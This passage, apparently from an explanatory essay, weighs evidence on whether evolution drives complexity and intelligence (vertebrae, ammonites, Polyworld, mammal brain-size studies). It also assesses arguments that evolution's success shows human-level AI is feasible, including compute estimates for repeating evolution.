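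McShea's own study was of the backbone. He took six measurements of each vertebra and used the differences between vertebrae as his measure of complexity. A typical fish has nearly identical vertebrae, while a mammal has distinct ones in the neck, back and pelvis. Maximum complexity has clearly risen since the first vertebrates, whose backbones were close to the lowest possible complexity, a column of identical parts.

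He then compared living animals with an ancestor in five groups of mammals: ruminants, squirrels, pangolins, whales and camels. He used six measurements and three ways of calculating the differences, which gave 90 comparisons. Most showed no significant difference between descendants and ancestor. Gould reports 13 significant decreases in complexity and nine significant increases. The subclades that McShea tested for skewness were skewed slightly towards simplicity, though not significantly, and the minimum complexity for vertebrates had hardly changed. All three tests pointed to a passive trend.

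That is good evidence against a strong drive in mammal backbones, but it can't exclude a weak one. A ratio of 13 to nine is quite consistent with even odds, and it would also not be very surprising if the true chance of an increase were 55 percent. The 90 comparisons also reuse the same animals, so they contain less information than 90 independent comparisons would.

Weak drives matter because they accumulate. If a lineage had a 51 percent chance of moving up at each step, it would gain an average of only 0.02 units per step. After 2,500 steps the average gain would be 50 units, equal to the standard deviation from chance, and after 10,000 steps it would be twice the standard deviation. A bias too small for any fossil study to detect could therefore dominate over long enough periods. Anyone who relies on this possibility still has to explain why so many simple lineages stayed simple, and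 undetected biases towards simplicity are equally possible.

#### Conflicting results on complexity

George Boyajian and Tim Lutz measured the wavy seams inside the shells of 615 genera of ammonites, extinct relatives of squid. Palaeontologists had long cited these seams as a classic case of rising complexity. According to Gould, Boyajian and Lutz found that simple seams persisted, that descendants showed no bias towards complicated ones, and that genera with complicated seams did not last longer. But in 1999 Bruce Saunders and colleagues studied the seams of older ammonites and their relatives, and found a driven trend towards greater complexity.

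John Cisne found what looks like another driven trend in the legs of aquatic arthropods, such as crabs and shrimps. Over nearly 300 million years, from the Cambrian to the late Permian, their legs became more specialised for different jobs, and the minimum level of specialisation rose along with the mean and maximum. Specialisation has not risen further in roughly the last 250 million years.

Gould was therefore too quick to suggest that lineages show no bias towards complexity, since some have shown one for tens or hundreds of millions of years. But the driven trends found so far are limited to particular features of particular groups, and at least one of them stopped. A tendency inherent in evolution should be far more widespread.

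### Arms races and the question of scale

In *Human chauvinism*, a review of Gould's book, the biologist Richard Dawkins (1997) agreed that humans are a poor yardstick for the history of life but objected that Gould had tested the wrong kind of progress. For Dawkins, a lineage progresses when it gets better at its own way of life by accumulating features that work together, as the parts of an eye do. This kind of progress doesn't require bacteria to disappear or the average animal to become more complex.

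Dawkins thought arms races were a major cause. Faster cheetahs kill the slower gazelles, so gazelles get faster, and then only faster cheetahs can catch them. Each side keeps making survival harder for the other, so selection can push in the same direction for much longer than it would if the animals were only adapting to the weather, which shifts back and forth between warmer and colder.

Gould had already conceded part of this in *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (1994). He wrote that trends, once started, may be locally predictable, and cited Geerat Vermeij's evidence that crabs' claws and the shells of the snails they eat both became stronger over time. But he denied that such arms races explain why crabs and snails exist in the first place.

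The two positions are largely compatible, because a trend can be driven at one scale and passive at another. Suppose 1,000 lineages start at 200, far from any wall, and each moves up or down by one at every step. Half have a 60 percent chance of moving up, and the other half have a 60 percent chance of moving down. After 400 steps, the first half averages 280 and the second 120. The mean of the whole group is still 200, although every lineage has followed a driven trend and the highest has reached about 340.

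*Evolutionary Trends* also describes the reverse case, in which a large group has a driven trend even though each branch within it only spreads out from its own minimum. That can happen if newer branches start from higher minimums and older ones die out. Evidence about one scale therefore doesn't settle what happens at another, and a biologist who says a trend is driven needs to specify the group and the period.

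Arms races are the most plausible biological mechanism for the inherent-drive claim. Drake's belief that brains grow in "all varieties of animals" would make sense if most arms races were contests of wits, but many are not, because prey can also respond with speed, armour, poison, camouflage or more offspring. All of these use energy that a bigger brain would also need. Fossil and comparative evidence on brain size is needed to determine whether arms races enlarged brains in most lineages.

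### Polyworld

Biologists can't rerun the history of life without natural selection, but Yaeger and colleagues ran a computer-simulated world called Polyworld without it to see how much complexity would arise anyway. Polyworld's simple agents look for food, mate and attack one another. Each has a small neural network for a brain, and its genes determine the network's layout and how quickly it learns.

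They first ran the world normally, so that agents with useful behaviour left more offspring, and recorded the time of every birth and death. They then ran it again from the same starting point in what they call lockstep mode. In this mode, the program chose two random agents as parents at each recorded birth time and killed a random agent at each recorded death time. The two runs had identical population sizes and similar amounts of mutation, but in lockstep mode an agent's behaviour had no effect on its survival or reproduction. The researchers ran ten such pairs for 30,000 time steps each, or about 400 generations.

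They measured the complexity of each agent's brain activity with a formula from information theory:

C = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | all the other neurons)

H(X), the entropy of the whole network, measures how varied its activity is. Each term in the sum is the variety that remains in one neuron's activity once the activity of all the others is known. If the neurons all fire independently, the two parts of the formula are equal and C is zero. If they all do the same thing, there is little variety, so C is low. C is high when the neurons do different things but still affect one another.

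Complexity rose both in the runs with natural selection and in the random runs. For roughly the first 4,000 steps it rose significantly faster under selection, which makes sense because the founding agents could not reproduce fast enough to sustain their numbers and had to improve or die out. The runs with selection then levelled off. The random runs overtook them by about step 7,000 and stayed significantly ahead from about step 8,000 to the end, with a typical complexity of 0.33 against 0.275.

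Yaeger and colleagues say the reversal happened because the agents had become good enough. Once their brains worked, most further changes did harm, so selection removed those changes and held complexity steady. In the random runs nothing removed them, and complexity continued to spread until the genes were thoroughly scrambled. In three of the ten runs with selection, complexity jumped again after step 20,000, apparently because the agents had found a better way to behave.

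Selection raised complexity when the agents needed it and restrained it afterwards. This counts against a simple rule that natural selection keeps favouring more complex brains, at least in a world as undemanding as this one. The researchers expected richer worlds, with more ways to survive, to produce more complex brains, but had not yet tested this.

A side experiment shows why this measure of complexity needs careful interpretation. When the researchers rewarded agents for complex brain activity, measured complexity rose to about 0.9, roughly three times the usual level. But the agents spent their time spinning, which would not have helped them find food or mates.

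### Complexity without selection

*The evolution of complexity without natural selection* (McShea, 2005) proposes a tendency that at first looks like the built-in one Gould rejected. Parts of an organism that start out alike tend to become different because each part accumulates its own variations. Similarly, the left and right shoes of a new pair start out matching and then wear in different places, without anyone intending it. McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon developed the idea in a 2010 book, *Biology's First Law*.

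In the simplest case, two parts start out identical and then change randomly and independently, with each generation adding a variance of s² to each part. After t generations, the expected squared difference between them is 2s²t. This difference grows in every lineage as long as the changes continue, even without selection. Because this tendency is the same in every lineage, McShea classes any resulting trend as driven.

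This is probably the nearest thing in evolutionary biology to an inherent drive, but it isn't a drive towards intelligence. McShea defines complexity here as the amount of difference between parts, whatever the parts do, so a junk heap counts as very complex. Intelligence requires nerve cells to be connected in ways that help an animal learn and decide, and random differences between cells are much more likely to damage those connections than improve them.

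According to McShea, the principle predicts only that the variants available to selection will be more complex on average. Selection may favour them, eliminate them or have no effect on them, so he leaves it uncertain whether a trend results. His own study of backbones is a fair test, because vertebrae are the kind of repeated parts that should become more different from one another. In the five groups of mammals, they showed no overall tendency to do so. Either something opposed the tendency or it was too weak to detect.

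### What a passive trend still implies

Even if the rise of intelligence was entirely passive, the maximum would still be likely to keep rising, as long as lineages kept varying and neither extinction nor a physical limit stopped them.

But the rise would slow down. In the equal-odds walk, the highest lineage needs four times as many steps in total to double its height. It would need about 85,000 steps to reach 1,000, while the highest of the lineages with 60 percent odds would need about 4,000. Increasing the number of lineages from 1,000 to a million would raise the maximum after 400 steps only from 68 to about 100.

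This slowing is the opposite of what Kurzweil and Erden describe, and it doesn't match the fossil record either. Gould notes that multicellular animals appear only after about five-sixths of life's history had passed, and that most of the major animal body plans then followed fairly quickly. A random walk with equal steps at a constant rate would not produce such a long wait followed by a burst. The steps probably grew because complex cells and flexible ways of building bodies made larger changes possible. The random walk shows that a maximum can rise without a drive, but it doesn't model the timing of evolution.

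A passive trend also does not guarantee that any particular lineage will rise. The lineage that is highest after 100 steps is as likely to go down next as up, and it has only about a 3 percent chance of being the highest after 400 steps. So if the trend in brains is passive, the success of the human lineage so far would be no reason to expect its brains to keep improving.

A passive trend also wouldn't guarantee that any lineage reaches a given level by a given date. A random walk eventually passes every level if it has unlimited time, but planets don't stay habitable forever. Gould thought that if life on Earth started over, the vast majority of reruns would never produce a self-conscious creature. He based this on the number of accidents in our own ancestry, such as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Those accidents show that we needed luck, but they are weaker evidence that nothing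 else would have become intelligent in our place. Whether something else would have depends partly on how often cleverness has evolved in separate lineages.

If the trend towards intelligence in animals was passive, then their evolution involved no drive that could carry over to machines and push them towards superintelligence. Technology may still have a strong driven trend of its own, since engineers deliberately select for capability.

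## The view that AI is feasible because evolution produced minds

People can expect advanced AI without believing that evolution tends towards intelligence. An unguided process produced human minds, so physical processes can produce minds, and engineers who can plan ahead should be able to build something comparable. This feasibility argument only requires evolution to have succeeded once.

### The comparison with flight

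In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI with heavier-than-air flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. Inventors struggled while their engines were too weak for their weight. Once engines were powerful enough, even clumsy designs flew. Inventors could then improve the aerodynamics by experiment, and within a few decades aircraft far surpassed birds.

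Moravec thought AI needed computing power as flight had needed engine power, and that AI researchers had far too little of it. He estimated that human vision performs about 10,000 simple operations on million-pixel images every second. The PDP-10, then the standard computer for AI research, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it about 1.6 million times too slow. He thought engineers could close a gap of roughly that size in ten years and perhaps match human abilities in the 1980s.

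That forecast was wrong, but the comparison with flight doesn't depend on it. Birds show that flight is possible, and people watched them for thousands of years before they built the first aeroplane.

Moravec also proposed a general principle that if a device is too difficult for our technology to design, we shouldn't expect to find it in nature. He also wrote that if we do find something in nature, designing an equally good one can't be impossibly difficult. These two statements are logically equivalent, so neither supports the other. Both assume that human designers can eventually solve any problem that evolution has solved, which is plausible but needs its own argument.

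*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a set of notes from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, responds to a closely related paper. The commenter shared Moravec's general optimism but doubted that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the computing power. The commenter also suspected that the computers of 1976 were already fast enough if someone knew how to program them. The two therefore agreed that AI was feasible but disagreed about whether it needed better hardware or better ideas.

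A common objection to the comparison is that brains are too complicated and mysterious to imitate. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* answers by imagining the same objection to aeroplanes. A sceptic could have pointed out that nobody understood how birds soar without flapping or steer without crashing, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them. All of this would have been true, but engineers built aeroplanes without having to reproduce everything a bird does. The analogy shows that the brain's complexity alone doesn't settle whether AI is feasible, but it doesn't show that intelligence is as easy to simplify as flight was.

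### Chalmers's two premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, states the argument as follows:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. Defeaters are things that stop intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, and he lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention.

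The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise. Chalmers supports it by noting that evolution worked without intelligence or forethought, so humans, who have both, should be able to do the same much faster. He accepts that critics could reply that evolution had supernatural help, relied on processes that no machine can reproduce, followed a history too complex to repeat, or was enormously lucky.

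To deal with these replies, he adds "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Someone who thinks evolution needed a miracle or extraordinary luck must now reject the first premise instead of the second. This clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it. The new wording also doesn't answer the reply about complex history, since a mechanical process can still be too long and intricate for anyone to repeat.

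In 2010, Chalmers thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, though he would have been surprised to see it within three decades. These dates were his own judgement and don't follow from the two premises.

### Two ways to fill in the argument

Chalmers's second premise packs several claims together. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate them into two arguments. They call one of these the argument from problem difficulty:

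1. Human intelligence is a product of evolution.
2. If evolution managed this, then the task was "non-hard" for a process of that kind.
3. If the task was non-hard for evolution, then engineers should not find it extremely difficult to build a machine with human-level intelligence.
4. If they don't find it extremely difficult, they will probably succeed before too long.
5. So engineers will build such a machine before long.

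"Non-hard" means roughly that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human minds, so most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. In the opposite scenario, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever develops it.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that the third premise requires some optimism about engineers, and that evidence for this optimism has to come from outside the argument. But too much optimism would make the argument pointless. If engineers can solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution, it doesn't matter whether intelligence was one of them. The argument is therefore most useful to someone who thinks engineers are at least as good as evolution at this kind of problem but not vastly better.

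Their argument from evolutionary algorithms describes a particular method. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that creates many variants of a design, tests them, keeps the best and varies those again. The argument has the same first two premises, and continues:

3. Before long, we will have computers fast enough to run evolutionary algorithms that match, on a human timescale, all the relevant work natural selection did in our evolutionary past.
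4. So before long, we will be able to use such algorithms to produce some of the same results, including human-level intelligence.

This version doesn't require engineers to have great insight into how minds work. It relies on computing power instead, so people can at least try to estimate how much they would need.

### The cost of repeating evolution

An evolutionary algorithm spends most of its effort on testing its variants. To test a design for a mind, Shulman and Bostrom assume, you have to run its brain and see how well it does. They therefore estimate how many neurons a computer would have to simulate to repeat the evolution of nervous systems:

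- The world contains about 10¹⁹ insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, that would make 10²⁴ neurons. This is generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand.
- Multiplying by ten to cover all other animals gives 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect the total, because before agriculture all human brains together contained fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons.
- Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, the simulation must run 10⁹ times faster than life.
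- Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 operations with a very simple model and about 1.2 million with an electrically realistic one. A still more detailed model would multiply the realistic figure by up to 10,000, giving about 10¹⁰. A more abstract model might divide the simple figure by up to 1,000, giving about 1.

The least demanding simulation therefore needs 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 1 = 10³⁴ operations per second, and the most demanding needs 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ = 10⁴⁴. Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, but their lower figure is a thousand times smaller than their inputs imply.

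The correction supports their conclusion that even another century of computing progress at the existing rate would not be enough. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer could perform about 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, reaching 10³¹ would take almost exactly a century, and reaching 10³⁴ would take about 120 years.

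Computers are still far below the range. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, performs 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That is about 220 times the 2012 figure, but LineShine would have to be about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times faster to reach even the corrected lower end.

People usually measure AI training runs by total operations, not operations per second. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so repeating evolution in one year would take between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. The low end of the range for evolution is about 600 trillion times that number. Even with Shulman and Bostrom's printed lower figure, repeating evolution would take about 600 billion times as many operations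 as Grok 4's training.

In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025), Jaeho Lee expected a site called Colossus 2 to more than double that number of runs per month by the end of 2026. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so 40 such runs a month would add up to about 10²⁸ operations a year. At that rate, the repeat of evolution that needs the least computation would take about 30 trillion years.

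Luke Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the largest site grew at that pace, it would need about 26 years of growth before it could complete the least demanding repeat of evolution in one year, and about 45 for the most demanding. But part of the growth comes from buying more chips, and nobody can keep multiplying their spending for decades. So brute-force evolution is a poor basis for a forecast unless engineers can greatly reduce the computation it needs.

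### Why natural selection is a wasteful way to search

Engineers could certainly evolve intelligence more efficiently than nature did, because natural selection was not directed at producing it. A large brain needs more food, and a clever animal may take longer to grow up. In a very dangerous place, it may die before it can use what it has learned. Selection for intelligence is weak under such conditions, so useful changes spread slowly, which delays later changes that build on them.

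Shulman and Bostrom describe several other kinds of waste:

- Much of selection's work has nothing to do with thinking. Immune systems and parasites, for example, keep evolving in response to each other.
- Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring, and creatures keep dying of them.
- Different mutations can have similar effects, but evolution can't use the results of one to predict the results of another.
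- A species can get stuck with a design that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists. An engineer would notice this and start again.

Engineers can also skip some of evolution's work. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the chemistry that powers living cells. That chemistry may have accounted for a large share of the selection in Earth's history. The commenter on Moravec's paper had made a similar point, that life was apparently very simple for most of evolutionary history. A designer could also give candidate minds gradually harder tests, and might evaluate each mind with far fewer operations than simulating an animal's whole life would take.

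But Shulman and Bostrom found no good way to estimate the total saving. They wrote that it could be five, ten or 25 orders of magnitude, where each order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Applied to the corrected range, those savings give very different totals:

| Saving | Operations at the low end | Operations at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10³⁶ | 3 × 10⁴⁶ |
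| 10 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |

If the saving is 25 orders of magnitude, even the most demanding version would need fewer operations than Grok 4's training, and LineShine could finish the least demanding in about a seventieth of a second. If the saving is ten, the least demanding version would need as many operations as about 60,000 Grok 4 training runs. The estimate is too uncertain to show whether the method will work this century.

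The total could also be higher, because the calculation covers brains but leaves out bodies and their surroundings. Real animals already had a physical world to live in, but a programmer would have to simulate one. Shulman and Bostrom think a simple artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. They may be right, though nobody has evolved a human-level mind in such an environment. They doubt that computational savings could make the argument from evolutionary algorithms succeed, so the evolutionary case for AI depends mostly on the argument from problem difficulty.

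### Selecting for capability on purpose

Intelligence in animals might have risen through a passive trend, only because lineages spread out from a simple beginning. Progress in AI could still be driven, because developers, unlike natural selection, are trying to make their systems more capable.

Suppose a company tries ten changes to its best model. Each is as likely to make the model worse as better, and the company keeps the best result only if it beats the current model. At least one change will help in 1,023 of every 1,024 rounds, so the model almost always improves even though the changes have no upward bias. Natural selection also keeps some variants and discards others, but it selects for reproduction, and greater intelligence is only one of many ways to reproduce more.

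AI companies do run this kind of search. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that they use a lot of their computing power to find out which training methods work best before starting a long, expensive run. Rather than making random changes, the training algorithm calculates how adjusting each of a neural network's internal numbers would affect its errors, then shifts them all in the direction that reduces the errors. Developers can also copy a good idea from a rival's model, while a crow can't inherit a useful gene from an octopus.

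The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine* that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. This usefully qualifies Moravec's claim that technological development is "essentially the same" process overall as biological evolution because both try many possibilities and keep the best. He was right at that level of description, but what drives a trend depends on who or what selects, and for which traits.

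A driven trend in AI would not be a trend in machines generally, because thermostats and pocket calculators have stayed simple, much as bacteria have. Developers also care about price and speed, and sometimes prefer a smaller model to a more capable one. Most importantly, the drive exists because people want more capable AI and pay for it. If they stopped, the drive would stop too, so it isn't the built-in tendency that Kurzweil and Drake had in mind.

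### How far one success can take the argument

Evolution has produced human-level minds, but no known process has produced a mind far beyond the human level. The feasibility argument alone therefore can't show that superintelligence is possible, just as bird flight didn't show that anything could fly faster than sound.

Chalmers recognised this and added two more premises. The first is that once people have human-level AI, they will soon build AI more intelligent than any human. This is likely if they built the human-level AI by a method they can easily improve, such as machine learning, but less likely if they copied a human brain into a computer, because a more accurate copy wouldn't be more intelligent. The second is that slightly superhuman AI will soon lead to superintelligence, because each generation of machines will design a better one.

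That last step assumes that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers considers the possibility of diminishing returns, where a 10 percent increase in intelligence yields a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. If that pattern continued forever, the total gain would be only about 21 percent.

Researchers still disagree about whether AI could improve itself rapidly through better software alone. Tom Davidson examines this question in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). Some software improvements are much more valuable in large training runs than in small ones, so they would contribute less if computing power stopped growing. Davidson guesses that this effect is small. Evolutionary history can't provide the data needed to settle the matter, and Davidson says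 AI companies would need to publish more of it.

The argument doesn't support inevitability either. Chalmers's conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", and two of his three kinds of defeater, disinclination and active prevention, are things people can choose. He thinks people probably can build human-level AI, and that they will if nothing stops them, but someone could accept both claims and still want to ban the technology.

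The most serious weakness is the assumption that human minds were not an extreme fluke. Any evolved civilisation will find that evolution produced it, however unlikely that was. Our existence alone therefore can't establish Shulman and Bostrom's second premise, that intelligence was easy to evolve. Moravec cited clever octopuses and crows as evidence that evolution had produced something similar more than once, but nobody has found another species with human-level abilities.

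If human minds were a fluke, the argument from evolutionary algorithms would fail, because a programmer might have to simulate vast numbers of planets to get one success. The effect on AI in general would be smaller, because engineers can study brains that already work, just as anyone can copy a winning lottery number after the draw. Chalmers also argues that engineers could eventually simulate a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that argument doesn't depend on how lucky evolution was. If the improbable step was the chemistry of the first cells, AI developers have already avoided it.

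### What existing AI systems add

When Moravec wrote, evolution's products were almost the only evidence that anything could do what minds do. By 2026, people could examine machines directly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a freely downloadable model, worked out from published security fixes how to attack six versions of the Firefox browser, without human help and for about $1,000 per version. This is direct evidence that a computer can do skilled intellectual work of that kind, so the claim doesn't need support from the evolution of apes.

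Forecasters have also largely stopped relying on the evolutionary argument. Sarma and colleagues review expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and scenario analysis. Some models of computing power use the computation needed to repeat evolution as an upper limit, but current systems suggest that this limit is far too high to be informative. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations in training. That is about three thousand trillion times fewer than the least demanding full repeat of evolution would require.

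Engineers trained these models largely on text that people had written, so the models started with the products of minds that evolution had already made. Because this shortcut depended on human intelligence already existing, the engineers did not repeat evolution with fewer resources.

The feasibility argument is still useful against someone who thinks AI will stall before it can do everything people can do. If current methods fail at some task that humans manage, such as learning a new job from a few days' experience, the human brain shows that a physical system can do it. But engineers can't infer from this how to build such a system, or whether finding the missing method will take two years or two hundred.

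## Whether brains have grown larger across the animal record

Nobody can test the intelligence of extinct animals, so people who want to know whether animals have become cleverer usually look at brain size. If evolution has a general drive towards intelligence, brains should have grown in most lineages, including many only distantly related to humans.

### Comparing brains with bodies

Elephants and whales have larger brains than people, but they also have far larger bodies. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, the brains of living mammals range from less than 0.1 grams in the Etruscan pygmy shrew to more than nine kilograms in some whales. Body size often accounts for as much as 95 percent of the variation in brain size. But *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* reports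 that animals of the same size can have brains that differ tenfold in size.

Relative brain size is a measure of that remaining difference. It compares an animal's brain with the brain that biologists would expect in a typical mammal of the same weight. The brain researcher Harry Jerison turned the comparison into a number, the encephalization quotient, or EQ:

EQ = E / (0.12 × P^(2/3))

E is the mass of the brain and P the mass of the body, both in grams. The exponent is 2/3 because Jerison thought of the brain as mapping the body's surface, and an animal that becomes eight times heavier without changing shape has only four times the surface area. The formula predicts a brain of about 204 grams for a 70-kilogram person. An actual human brain weighs about 1,370 grams, which gives an EQ of 6.7.

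Jerison, Early and colleagues (2025), in *Digitized endocasts and brains*, measured 172 brains and endocasts, which are casts of the inside of a skull. Some of their results:

| Animal | When it lived | Brain (g or ml) | Body (kg) | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Arctocyon*, an early mammal | 58 million years ago | 7 | 16 | 0.09 |
| *Hyracotherium*, an early horse | 53 million years ago | 24 | 11 | 0.41 |
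| *Mesohippus*, a later horse | 32 million years ago | 86 | 29 | 0.77 |
| Zebra | Today | 625 | 300 | 1.16 |
| House cat | Today | 25 | 3 | 1.02 |
| Chimpanzee | Today | 371 | 50 | 2.28 |
| Monk saki, a small monkey | Today | 40 | 1.5 | 2.52 |
| Human | Today | 1,370 | 70 | 6.72 |

EQ depends on body size as well as brain size. A draft horse in the same collection has a larger brain than an Arabian, but its EQ is only 0.85 against the Arabian's 1.03 because it weighs twice as much. Estimating brain size from the skull can also distort EQ. A koala's brain doesn't fill its skull, so a cast of the skull gives an EQ of 0.66, while a cast of the brain gives 0.29. Skulls are usually a better guide than that in birds and mammals, but nobody can check this in an extinct species.

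### Jerison's plot and the elephant's nose

In the 1970s Jerison plotted the relative brain size of vertebrate groups over the past 200 million years. All the lines start low. The lines for birds, hoofed mammals and carnivores climb, and those for humans and dolphins end far above the rest. Lineweaver thinks Drake and Sagan mainly had these data in mind when they appealed to the fossil record, and he calls them probably the best evidence for a trend.

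He nevertheless rejects it, first because of how people chose the trait. Humans have about the highest EQ of any animal, and Lineweaver argues that people put EQ on the vertical axis for this reason. Any trait that is extreme today must have become extreme at some point, so its history will look like an upward trend.

To show this, he invented the "nasalization quotient", the length of an animal's nose divided by the length of its body. Elephants have the highest score. Their ancestors had shorter noses the further back one goes, so a plot of the past 200 million years seems to show a trend towards longer noses. But in most other lineages, relative nose length stayed about the same. The same method can produce a downward trend. Humans have unusually small olfactory lobes, the parts of the brain that handle smell, so someone who plotted their size could conclude that evolution tends to shrink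 them.

This is a good reason to ignore the human line when looking for a general trend. But Lineweaver also redraws the plot without dolphins, birds, hoofed mammals and carnivores, and observes that all the remaining increase is in the line leading to humans. The argument about trait choice doesn't justify removing those animals, because nobody chose EQ because birds or horses score well on it. He argues separately that their shared ancestry with us makes them weak evidence, but they do at least show that brains grew in more than one lineage.

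Lineweaver also objects that the lines represent groups of very unequal size. The human line represents one species, while the line for lower vertebrates represents tens of thousands, so counting how many lines rise gives humans the same weight as all lower vertebrates combined. He expects that if Jerison had drawn a line for every species, some would rise, some would fall and the vast majority would stay flat.

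But counting species has a problem too. There are about 10,000 species of bird, and the bird line rises, so weighting by species would make that part of the trend look stronger. If the common ancestor of those birds already had an enlarged brain, this method would count a single enlargement about 10,000 times. A fair test has to count changes along the branches of the family tree.

### A curve instead of a line

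The Marsh–Lartet rule, named after the nineteenth-century fossil hunters Othniel Marsh and Édouard Lartet, holds that relative brain size in mammals tends to increase over time. Palaeontologists proposed it long before EQ existed. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) tested the rule with data on 1,504 species.

Researchers first had to work out how large a brain to expect for a given body mass. For about a century, biologists had plotted brain mass against body mass on logarithmic axes and drawn a straight line through the points. The encephalization quotient (EQ) assumes such a line. But the slope of the best-fitting line differed between groups of mammals, and biologists had proposed many explanations.

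Venditti and colleagues found that a single curve fits the relationship between brain and body mass better than a separate line for each group. The curve flattens as bodies get larger, and its slope is about 44 percent lower for the largest mammals than for the smallest. If a body ten times heavier came with a brain six times heavier among the smallest mammals, it would come with a brain less than three times heavier among the largest.

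In *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025) extend their earlier result to 4,679 species, from bees to whales, and report that nearly all of the groups they examined fit one curve. For the sperm whale, a straight line predicts a brain of about 12 kilograms, while the curve predicts about seven. The actual brain weighs about 7.8 kilograms, which is 35 percent less than the line predicts but about 11 percent more than the curve predicts.

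The curve seems to arise from variation within species. In 376 vertebrate species with measurements for at least ten individuals each, Baker and colleagues found that bigger individuals have bigger brains, but that the difference tends to be smaller in large species. Once they accounted for this, the comparison between species no longer showed a curve. They don't know why the difference is smaller in large species.

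An old ranking by EQ is therefore unfair to large animals, and Jerison's plot needs correcting too. Human brains will still look unusually large after the correction, but a small apparent rise in relative brain size in some other group could easily become a fall.

### Testing for direction

With the curve in place, Venditti and colleagues could ask whether relative brain size had changed mostly upwards. Their test has four steps:

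1. Estimate how fast relative brain size changed on each branch of the family tree, compared with a background rate for all mammals.
2. Stretch the fast branches and shrink the slow ones. A branch that lasted ten million years at three times the background rate counts as 30.
3. Add up the adjusted branches from the root of the tree to each species, which gives the total amount of change in that species' history.
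4. Check whether the species with more change in their history have larger relative brains.

The random walks described earlier show why this works. Without an upward bias, and with no wall nearby, a lineage that takes more steps usually ends further from its starting point, but is as likely to end below that point as above it. If there is an upward bias, lineages that take more steps end higher on average.

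Across all mammals, species with more change had larger brains, as the Marsh–Lartet rule predicts. But when Venditti and colleagues let the result differ between groups, they found that the whole apparent trend came from three of the ten: rodents, carnivores and primates. The trend was about twice as steep in primates as in rodents. They found no significant trend in bats, whales, even-toed hoofed mammals, two groups of marsupials, the group that includes shrews and moles, or the group that includes elephants and sloths.

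Whales are absent, which is surprising because dolphins have one of the steepest lines on Jerison's plot. Dolphins have very large brains, but apparently not because of a general evolutionary pressure on whales toward larger brains. The trend among carnivores may not be general either. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* describes work by Shultz and Dunbar, who found that relative brain size rose at an accelerating rate in the dog family but hardly rose in the cat family.

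Venditti and colleagues reconstructed brain and body mass at each fork of the evolutionary tree and found that brain mass had increased on more than 80 percent of primate branches, and body mass on fewer than 65 percent. So primates didn't acquire large relative brains by shrinking their bodies. But the 80 percent figure isn't independent evidence of a trend, because the researchers had built the trend into the model they used for the reconstruction.

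On the branch leading to humans, relative brain size evolved at 23 times the background rate. This rate describes variance, and the typical size of a change grows with the square root of variance, so the typical change would be about five times as large as at the background rate. Rates were also high on the branches leading to Temminck's mouse (about 21 times the background rate) and living elephants (16 times). A high rate can reflect either an increase or a decrease in relative brain size.

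A driven trend, in which most lineages are under pressure in the same direction, therefore seems to have existed in primates for more than 55 million years. Gould was right that a maximum can rise without such pressure, but this trend makes a purely passive account of the human brain hard to defend.

The same result counts against Drake's claim that brains grow in "all varieties of animals". A drive inherent in evolution should act on bats and antelopes as well as on monkeys. The three orders with a trend are arguably not a small exception, since they contain more than half the species in the comparison between groups. But Venditti and colleagues found no trend among the 298 bats in the sample, although a modest trend could have gone undetected in smaller groups, such as the 45 whales and the 35 species from the shrew and mole group.

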